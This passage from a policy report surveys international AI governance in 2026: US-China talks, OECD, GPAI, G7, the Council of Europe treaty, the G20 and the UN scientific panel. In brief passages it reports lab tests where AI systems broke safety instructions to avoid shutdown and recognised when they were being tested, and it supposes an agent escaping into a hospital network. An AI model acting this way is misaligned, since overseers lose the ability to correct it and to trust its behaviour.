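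Direct talks are also a format that both governments currently accept. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told APEC leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His administration is therefore unlikely to negotiate safety standards at the UN, but it has agreed to a direct channel with China.

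The agreement so far covers warnings, not what companies must do to prevent an accident. Abiri says that an incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong, and that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. That would be far harder. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China and now works at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told the Brookings event that arms control was not yet a suitable model, partly because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data.

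China's aims are also unclear. Tsinghua CISS notes that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, so the Americans have proposed many of the topics. This may explain why the September agreement looked so American to the journalist who questioned Guo.

The talks are also fragile because they depend on the trade relationship. The same officials negotiate both, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The same day, China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" groupings in AI when asked about a declaration the United States had just signed with nine other countries (Yicai, 2026, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子*). Either side could suspend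 the AI talks in retaliation for something unrelated, as China did with nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new chip restrictions, which supports his claim a little. The link with trade may even help, because trade talks bring senior officials together regularly, while the 2024 Geneva channel had no such routine. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as an effort to make stability more durable. For now, the relationship still depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are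 in charge."

Other governments can't attend the dialogue, have seen no record of it and have no right to a warning. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory into a hospital network in Nairobi, the September texts would not require anyone to tell Kenya. The United States and China could warn countries at risk, or share the less sensitive results of their technical exchanges, without admitting anyone else to the talks, but neither has publicly offered to do so.

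## The OECD, GPAI, the G7, the G20 and the Council of Europe

Most governments are not part of the talks between the United States and China, and work on AI through bodies they already belong to. In 2023 Britain promised not to duplicate the work of four of these: the OECD, GPAI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima Process. Britain now hopes to agree rules for frontier AI in a fifth body, the G20 group of large economies.

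| Body | Who belongs | Main work on AI | Legal force | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 countries, mostly wealthy | AI Principles, 2019, revised 2024 | None | Database of national policies; progress reports |
| GPAI | 44 countries since its merger with the OECD's AI work | Expert projects | None | The OECD's programme of work |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU | Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | None | Companies' published answers to a questionnaire |
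| Council of Europe | 46 European countries; others may join its AI treaty | Framework Convention, 2024 | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | Reports to a conference of the parties |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | AI Principles, 2019; Chapel Hill statement, 2026 | None | Whatever the next presidency chooses |

### The OECD principles

The OECD's members adopted its AI Principles on 22 May 2019, after preparatory work by a group of more than 50 experts. Six non-members joined them at the same time, bringing the total to 42 countries. The principles are an OECD recommendation, which has no legal force, but governments that adhere to them make a political commitment to follow them.

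Under five of the principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be open enough for people to understand and challenge its results, be robust, secure and safe, and have someone accountable for it. Five more are recommendations to governments on research, infrastructure, regulation, skills and international cooperation.

The OECD's definition of an AI system has probably had more effect than the principles it came with. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives". In November 2023, a week after the Bletchley Park summit, the OECD changed this to "explicit or implicit objectives", so that a system could count as AI even if nobody had written its goals down. It also added "content" to the list of things AI systems can produce, to cover chatbots and image generators. The EU's AI Act and the Council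 of Europe's treaty both use nearly the same wording. This helps companies that operate in several countries, because they don't have to ask in each one whether their product is AI.

Ministers revised the principles on 3 May 2024, less than three weeks before the Seoul summit. Under the new text, people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The text also covers false information, environmental sustainability and responsible conduct by companies throughout a system's life, and it recommends that governments make their rules compatible with one another. The passage on shutting systems down is close to the concerns raised at Bletchley Park, but the principles apply to every kind of AI and include no test or threshold for the most dangerous systems.

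The OECD follows up on its AI principles mainly by collecting and publishing information. Its online observatory, opened in 2020, lists national AI policies, and a newer monitor uses press reports to track AI incidents. A government that ignores the principles faces no penalty other than comparing unfavourably with other countries.

The OECD attended the leaders' session in Seoul and has advised on the *International AI Safety Report*. *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, published on the OECD's AI site the month before the Paris summit, describes the summits as complementing "more formal avenues of cooperation", including the OECD, the G7 and the G20. It also warns against letting the summits' agenda spread into other organisations' work, as more or less happened in Paris and New Delhi.

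### GPAI and its merger with the OECD

GPAI began as a proposal by Emmanuel Macron and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, in 2018, when Canada chaired the G7. They wanted an international scientific panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The Trump administration opposed it, fearing that it would lead to heavy regulation. The United States dropped its opposition in May 2020, and Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, said that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's misuse of technology. Six years later, Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. GPAI was a group of like-minded countries with no power over its members, so the two positions are less contradictory than they sound.

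GPAI started on 15 June 2020 with 14 countries and the EU, by which time it had moved some way from the original plan. GPAI was meant to turn principles into practice through applied projects, and members had to support the OECD's principles to join. Ministers sat on a council, and a separate group of experts from universities, companies and civil society did the work. The experts had four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The OECD provided the secretariat in Paris. To support the experts, Canada paid for a centre of expertise in Montreal and France paid for one in Paris, and Japan added a third in Tokyo in 2024.

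Some of the projects were useful. In 2023, for example, one group of experts proposed that companies not release a powerful text generator without a reliable tool for detecting what it had written. But GPAI had no good way of getting governments to act on such ideas. The experts largely chose their own projects. Ministers met about once a year and had no duty to respond. Much of the work relied on volunteers and on money from two governments.

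GPAI also overlapped with the OECD, which had its own network of AI experts working on similar subjects from the same city. Twenty-two of GPAI's eventual 28 member countries also belonged to the OECD. China was not a member, so GPAI could not claim to represent the whole world. ChatGPT then brought AI to national leaders' attention, and in 2023 they discussed it at the G7 and at Bletchley Park. By the time GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi that December, six weeks after Bletchley Park, two newer forums had published the year's main international texts on frontier AI.

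On 3 July 2024, again in New Delhi, GPAI and the OECD announced that they would combine their work on AI under GPAI's name. The new partnership's 44 members were the OECD's 38 and the six countries that had belonged only to GPAI (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore). All were to take part on an equal footing, and the two sets of experts became one community.

The merger is a rare and useful example of governments deliberately reducing the number of AI forums. It removed duplication and gave India and Brazil a say in the OECD's AI work without requiring them to join the OECD. However, the experts lost some of their independence, because they now worked inside an organisation whose agenda governments set. Conditions were unusually favourable, since the two bodies shared a secretariat, had overlapping membership and did not seriously disagree about aims. Merging, say, the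 G7's work with a body that includes China would be much harder.

GPAI has kept its name but has been much less visible since the merger. Brookings does not include it in a long guide to the AI meetings of summer 2026, and the G20 ministers who met that September did not mention it. The merger may have worked, so that people now think of GPAI's output as the OECD's. Governments may also prefer to make important statements about AI elsewhere.

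### The Hiroshima Process

The G7 began the Hiroshima Process under Japan's presidency in May 2023. Its main result, a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, came out on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened. The code's 11 actions for developers include identifying and reducing risks before and after release, publishing what their systems can and can't do, reporting incidents, protecting their models from theft, and helping users recognise material made by AI.

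The code is more specific about severe risks than the Bletchley Declaration. It lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. British ministers now talk most about the last of these dangers, which probably seemed the most remote in 2023.

To find out what companies do under the code, the OECD tested a reporting framework with 20 organisations in 2024 and opened it on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. Companies answer a common seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, protect their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies.

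Taking part is voluntary, and nobody checks whether the answers are true. A company can also describe its present practice in full without saying when it would stop developing a model, though saying so was the central promise of the Seoul commitments. The questions are the same for everyone, however, so readers can compare companies more easily than with the safety frameworks each company designed for itself. The leaders in Seoul supported the code, and Japan has organised a "Friends Group" of about 50 countries, inside and outside the G7, that back the code's aims.

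### The G7 at Évian

The reporting framework was updated in May 2026, around the time of a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. The G7 leaders met at Évian a month later and adopted nine declarations. Brookings notes that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process. The declaration most relevant to AI, on protecting children online, included commitments to design age-appropriate chatbots and to act together against sexual abuse images made with AI. Leaders also discussed supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

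Over lunch, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Canada welcomed the idea, but the lunch produced nothing binding. The G7 already had a code for such companies, and these two, among its most prominent participants, had both answered its questionnaire. The new proposal suggests that Amodei and Hassabis did not think the code was enough, although they may also have wanted to secure President Trump's support by putting the United States in charge.

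The Hiroshima Process can continue despite the leaders' silence, since the OECD can run a questionnaire without them. But reporting is voluntary, and companies do it partly because leaders seem to care, so they could easily stop if leaders no longer mention the process.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has 46 member states and is best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the first international treaty on AI that is meant to be legally binding. The EU and 11 non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico, helped to negotiate it, but China and India did not.

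The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The first ten signatories were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit. By the autumn of 2025 the treaty had more than 15 signatories, but none had ratified it. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it.

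States that ratify the treaty must ensure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights and doesn't undermine democratic institutions. They must provide ways for people to complain, and arrange for risks to be assessed before and during a system's use. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Each party reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that.

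Three exceptions limit the treaty's value for frontier AI:

- A government doesn't have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law.
- National defence is outside the treaty altogether.
- Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

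The research exception matters most for loss of control. If a company trained a very capable model and used it only inside its own laboratory, perhaps to build the next model, the treaty would barely apply unless the work fell under the limit on that exception. The Seoul ministers' statement has a similar gap.

The treaty is also less strict with private companies than with the state. A government may apply the treaty's rules to companies directly or choose "other appropriate measures" to reach the same ends. Negotiators accepted this partly to keep the United States involved. The compromise may have secured only an American signature, since ratification now looks very unlikely under the Trump administration, which rejects global governance of AI.

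The treaty's defenders can still point out that no other text described here would give anyone a legal claim against a government. A treaty is also more likely than a declaration to survive a change of leader. For people harmed by a biased welfare system or police camera, the treaty could become more useful than anything agreed at a summit, though it was not designed to give developers a standard for when a model is too dangerous to build.

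### The G20 before Chapel Hill

According to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), the G20 brings together 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, mainly to discuss the world economy. China, India, Russia, Brazil and Saudi Arabia all belong. In June 2019, under Japan's presidency, G20 members endorsed the G20 AI Principles, which were taken from the OECD's May 2019 text. China and Russia thus accepted wording about safe and accountable AI that they had not helped draft. Like the AI summits, the G20 has no permanent secretariat, and its presidency passes to a different country each year.

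Turobov (2025), a researcher at the University of Cambridge, is optimistic about this record. His team examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in the passages on AI governance. He concludes that the G20 has quietly built up cooperation while others talked about an arms race. This is weak evidence of what governments were doing, because G20 members have to approve these texts and would hardly ever describe themselves as rivals. Meanwhile, the same governments were restricting chip exports and subsidising their own industries.

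As G20 chair in 2025, South Africa made AI a priority and set up a task force on it. Ministers could not agree, which Research ICT Africa's *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* (2025) called "gravely concerning". The leaders still adopted a declaration in Johannesburg that November, linking AI to development and equal access. The United States took no part, and the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* warned that Washington risked being left out. A year later, the United States held the presidency and could set the agenda.

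### The Chapel Hill statement

Before the G20 ministers arrived, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, as Stan reported on 1 September in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026). The ministers met on 1 and 2 September in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and agreed the *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026) and a set of policy guidelines. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that "all 20 countries" had agreed and that it had taken "an enormous amount of work" (IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026)).

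The most important sentence, which appears in both texts, calls on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". The first half closely matches Kratsios's argument in New Delhi that governance has to be local. Others probably wrote the second half. According to Yicai, Jiang Chenghua, a Chinese vice-minister of commerce, told the meeting that China wanted a broadly accepted global system and supported the UN as the main channel for setting AI standards. Given that position, China could hardly have endorsed the sentence without the second half.

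The rest of the statement has six parts, on innovation policy, public services, skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains. The word "safety" occurs once, in a passage on comparing test data for traded goods. The G20 ministers instead speak of "secure and trustworthy" AI and say that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Consumers can judge how well a chatbot writes letters but not whether it would help someone make a pathogen.

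The G20's guidelines, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), advise governments to rely on existing sector regulators where they can and to weigh the drawbacks of adopting a technology late. New regulation should deal only with "novel considerations" that existing law can't adequately address. This exception helps the case for rules on frontier AI, since a system that escapes its developer's control is a novel problem that no existing sector covers. The statement also encourages members to advance "measurement science for AI", a phrase close to the new name of the safety institutes' network.

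Agreement among the United States, China, Russia and Europe was still an achievement. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reported that the G20's finance ministers failed to get full Chinese support for their own statement that week. But the governments agreed mainly not to interfere with one another. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) found that large differences over oversight and safety remained.

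### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December 2026. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, had not been expected to use it for AI. Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that his team did not see AI as a priority in itself.

On the eve of the UN General Assembly in September, he told reporters that warnings from people who knew the technology had changed his mind, though he did not want to be a "doom-monger" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He offered Britain as an "honest broker" that had its own expert institute and good relations with the EU, the United States and China. In his speech to the Assembly, he promised to put AI at the centre of the presidency and work towards common principles and standards. Koopman (2026), in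 *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported his view that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions.

The plan got a name on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of parliamentary committees. In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government calls for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

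- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public are informed.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

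The second and third guardrails have precedents. The Hiroshima code already calls on companies to report incidents, and the Seoul ministers accepted a role in promoting outside evaluations. A compact could also specify who reports to whom, how fast, and what access the independent experts get. The fourth guardrail is largely aspirational.

The first guardrail is the hardest. The day before, the AI Security Institute had sent Burnham a letter, which he asked it to publish. In the letter, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, the institute says there are "no known methods" for making sure a model always acts as its developers intend. It adds that no reliable evidence shows that today's safety techniques will work on more capable systems, and that companies already use AI to build new models. Taken literally, the first guardrail requires something that Britain's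 own experts say nobody can guarantee. It could be a goal for research, or it could mean that developers must not build systems they can't control. The second reading would be a far stronger commitment than any government has accepted, and Burnham doesn't say in the announcement which one he means.

Henry de Zoete, the Bletchley Park organiser who now directs the institute, is one of the letter's two signatories. The institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) had argued in July that the institute gives Britain "international standing that capital cannot buy", and it is Burnham's strongest asset.

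### Doubts about the plan

*«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek news report of 4 December, relays a Politico analysis of the plan that lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, warnings from technology companies and strains inside the British government. In WhatsApp chats, colleagues who know more about technology apparently scorned Burnham's remark that the issue had grown unthinkably in four months. The disagreements go back to at least October, when *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that could not agree how far rules should go or which risks they should cover.

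In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of the United States and China. Each presents a different problem. Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but called warnings that it threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX", and his officials have just spent a year persuading the G20 not to build new oversight. China says it wants global rules but wants them made through the UN.

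Britain also has no AI law to offer as a model. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement first and legislate later. This avoids imposing rules on British companies that their competitors don't face, but other governments may reasonably ask why they should accept guardrails that Britain hasn't yet adopted.

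Politico compares Burnham with Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who brought leaders to London in 2009 to tighten financial regulation. Without a treaty, Brown's summit created the Financial Stability Board, which still coordinates financial rules. But by then banks had already failed, and every government at the summit was losing money. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. Burnham has had a worrying letter and a serious cyber-attack on Britain's welfare department, which he believes AI tools enabled. These may push Britain to act, but other governments have not suffered the same shock.

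Timing is another difficulty. The Manchester summit is planned for November 2027, and Burnham told MPs that the world was already at a "tipping point" (Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). He also said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If he is right about the speed, a compact in a year's time could come too late to affect the systems that worry him.

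### Why the G20 and not the summit series?

Britain started the AI summits, and the next one is in Geneva, five months before Manchester. Yet the government did not mention Bletchley Park or Geneva in its announcement of the compact. Burnham has explained why he thinks Britain is well placed to lead, but not why he prefers the G20, so the reasons that follow are inferences.

Britain will chair the G20, so Burnham can choose the theme, appoint the sherpa and keep frontier AI on the agenda for a whole year of meetings. In Geneva, the Swiss will set the agenda, and they have not settled on frontier AI as their main subject.

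Membership is probably another reason. The G20 includes 11 of the 15 countries that the Oxford memo proposed for a small frontier AI group, all except the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. G20 leaders also normally attend in person, although the United States was absent from Johannesburg. By contrast, the United States and China both sent fairly junior delegations to the AI summit in New Delhi.

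However, the G20 works by consensus, so Russia or Saudi Arabia could block a sentence on frontier AI as easily as the United States could. AI would also compete with debt, trade and wars for leaders' attention. The companies that build the models have no regular seat, nor do most of the scientists and campaigners who attended the AI summits. Britain endorsed the Chapel Hill statement only three weeks before Burnham called for common standards, and any member that dislikes his compact can cite the statement's sentence on sovereignty against it.

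Burnham may not need every country to take part. According to the Politico analysis, he aims partly to unite wealthy countries around common standards in a "coalition of the willing". Britain used a smaller group similarly on the second day at Bletchley Park. A coalition would be quicker to assemble and could include Singapore or the Netherlands as guests. But if it left out China or the United States stayed away, it would not cover the laboratories that build most frontier AI.

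## The United Nations: a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue

A coalition of willing countries, like the one Burnham may build, would leave out most governments. The United Nations has 193 member states, and in 2025 they created two bodies for AI. The UN Scientific Panel assesses the evidence, and governments and others meet at the Global Dialogue to discuss how to respond.

### How the two bodies came about

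The General Assembly, where each state has one vote, adopted its first resolution devoted to AI on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and the resolution dealt mainly with safe, secure and trustworthy systems. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a second resolution, led by China, on helping developing countries build the skills and infrastructure they need to use AI. Neither resolution is legally binding or covers military AI. Safety and capacity-building have competed for attention in the UN's work on AI ever since.

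UN Secretary-General António Guterres formed an advisory body of outside experts in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), came out the following September. The report found that 118 states took part in none of seven leading AI initiatives, and it proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Member states accepted both proposals that month in the Global Digital Compact but took another 11 months to agree on the details.

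In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke describes what divided governments. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks. The bloc wanted governments to have some way of guiding the panel and more say in choosing its members. Richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to guide it. Most governments agreed that the panel needed protection from big technology companies and distance from the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and donors' money. Governments could not agree on detailed working rules, so they left the panel to write its own.

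The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add shorter briefs on particular subjects. The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year. Neither body may deal with military AI.

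### The 40 members and the vote against them

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations. Guterres recommended 40 of them, 19 women and 21 men, as a single list. They come from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Eight are from Africa, while only three African governments attended the Bletchley Park summit.

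On 12 February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the list. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it, while US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

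Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, whose links with a state-owned bank it considered a possible conflict of interest. The United States objected more broadly, though it had let the resolution creating the panel pass without a vote less than six months before. The two American members kept their places because they don't represent their government.

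Some members work for the companies whose products the panel assesses. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. Without them, the panel would know less about how companies build frontier AI, but their presence makes clear rules on conflicts of interest more important.

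In March the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

### What the panel found

The panel published its first report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue. Members had met online more than 60 times and once in person, and Ressa told reporters that they had written the report in about a month and a half. They called it preliminary and plan a full report for 2027.

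The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that AI is advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern it. It cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete had been doubling every four to seven months. The panel found no scientific guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems had broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and leading models were getting better at recognising when they were being tested. The panel concluded that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control may lead to "catastrophic outcomes", and the word "catastrophic" has not appeared in a summit declaration since Bletchley Park.

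The report also covers who builds AI and who is affected by it. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the experts to assess a frontier model. The panel also examined how poorly AI works in most languages. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, a translation program turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Even AI without advanced capabilities can make a mistake like this, which could kill a patient.

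Governments therefore face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma. If they act now, the evidence may be weak, but if they wait for better evidence, it may be too late. The panel found that AI was making biological weapons easier to develop, but that scientists still poorly understood how large the danger was. It also counted over 40 kinds of governance instruments, from laws to company codes, and found that people rarely measured whether these worked.

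### Why the panel makes no recommendations

At the launch, a journalist from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not called for an international body to examine models before release. Bengio and Ressa replied that recommendations were not their job, according to a United Nations transcript. Bengio said making them would politicise the work and damage the panel's ability to provide evidence. Ressa conceded that this might sound like a cop-out, but thought it made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

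The panel had little choice, because governments had written the restriction into the resolution. The restriction also makes sense for a group with members from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel. They could probably agree that nobody knows how to control a very capable agent, but would have found it much harder to agree on who should inspect the laboratories.

The panel did not keep strictly to the rule, however. It described the existing forums, including the AI summits, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", said that more sustained processes were needed, and called a UN-based platform "one promising option". The wording is mild but close to a recommendation, and it concerns the same question on which the United States had objected to the panel.

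Forty very different people broadly accept the panel's text, but readers can't see which stronger warnings, or which doubts about the warnings, the members left out to reach consensus. Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most disputed claims needed the most evidence and negotiation.

### Doubts about its independence

Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published this complaint, among others, during the week of the Dialogue. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel has not shown how it stays independent of industry or governments. The panel's report names the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what conditions, and it contains no declarations of members' interests.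 The panel also criticised developers for assessing their own systems, but relied heavily on evidence from developers for its claims about what AI can do.

Tucker and colleagues also asked why frontier AI and catastrophic risk received more space than the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent panel members, but did not accuse anyone of dishonesty. One of the group, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel. The group wanted the panel to explain how it chooses priorities and settles disagreements, publish members' interests and set up a committee to manage conflicts of interest. They also wanted pooled funding, so that no donor could be linked to a particular piece of work.

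The panel does not appear to have replied publicly to the criticism. The UN's FAQ, written earlier, addresses part of it. Members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. These rules are fairly reassuring about interference by governments but less so about industry, because the resolution requires members to disclose their interests but doesn't say that anyone must publish them.

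The secretariat is another weak point. Oweke says governments were unwilling to let the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run it, but that office now coordinates it. The staff who help draft the text answer to the panel on its content, though. Publishing the declarations and the working rules would take little effort and answer much of the criticism. On the day of the appointment vote, Britain asked for the rules to be published, long before the researchers in Umeå did.

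In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) makes a different objection, that the panel's definition of AI hides the people responsible for it. Salvaggio did find one passage sensible, where the panel traced harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo, where Switzerland will hold the AI summit a year later. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired it. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 163 countries sent delegations, so 30 member states sent none. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service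 (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries.

The agenda had four themes:

- AI's opportunities and its effects on society
- the divide between countries that have AI capacity and those that don't
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including how different national rules can work together
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight

The organisers had consulted governments, companies, researchers and campaigners for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that only governments ranked capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first. Most UN members are developing countries with no frontier laboratory to regulate, so their governments ask for computing power, training and money. The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, told the Dialogue that governance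 needed financing and measurable progress.

Capacity-building and safety overlap more than the ranking suggests. A government without specialists can't test a model or judge a company's safety claims, so some capacity-building is also safety work. But a programme that only helps ministries buy chatbots would do nothing for safety, and a general call for "capacity" could mean either kind of programme.

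The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. This was a low-level presence for the country with the most frontier developers, but a boycott might have been expected. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the head of the same office, had attacked the Dialogue, and American diplomats had called it an overreach.

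Guterres asked for a global system of governance and warned against letting AI "vibe-code" humanity's future, a reference to programmers who accept whatever code an AI writes. He proposed a pledge on child safety and wanted all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. He also called for controls on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue may not deal with military AI.

López and Tammsaar wrote a summary in place of a declaration negotiated by governments. Like the British chair's summary in 2023, it commits nobody to anything. According to the abstract in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the summary lists four areas of "emerging convergence": AI offers great benefits if people weigh them against the risks; divides in computing, data and skills persist and need investment; everyone must protect human rights, and especially children; and no government,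 company or institution can govern AI alone. The abstract does not mention frontier AI or the testing of models, although safety was one of the four themes and the first choice of most groups outside government.

Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea will chair the next session, due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The two ambassadors must consult governments and try to agree "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. This task is harder than the previous session's because states will have to negotiate a text for the first time in this process.

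It is also the last session with a definite mandate. The resolution describes the Dialogue as annual but sets a place only for 2026 and 2027. It leaves the future of both the panel and the Dialogue to a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The panel's members have been appointed until February 2029, so they could still be writing annual reports for the Dialogue after it has been discontinued.

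### AI for Good and its commission

The UN had a large AI meeting long before the Dialogue. Its telecommunications agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), launched the AI for Good summit in 2017 and runs it with about 50 other UN bodies and the Swiss government. The summit is part conference and part trade fair. The 2026 summit ran from 7 to 10 July, overlapping with the Dialogue by a day. Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026) reports a record number of visitors.

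AI for Good already had its own policy meeting. ITU's *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025) describes the "AI Governance Dialogue" that the agency held with ministers, companies and researchers on 10 July 2025. The UN started its universal Dialogue a year after the ITU, one of its own agencies, had held this meeting in the same city under nearly the same name. The UN Dialogue and AI for Good were held back to back, so delegates could attend both in one trip.

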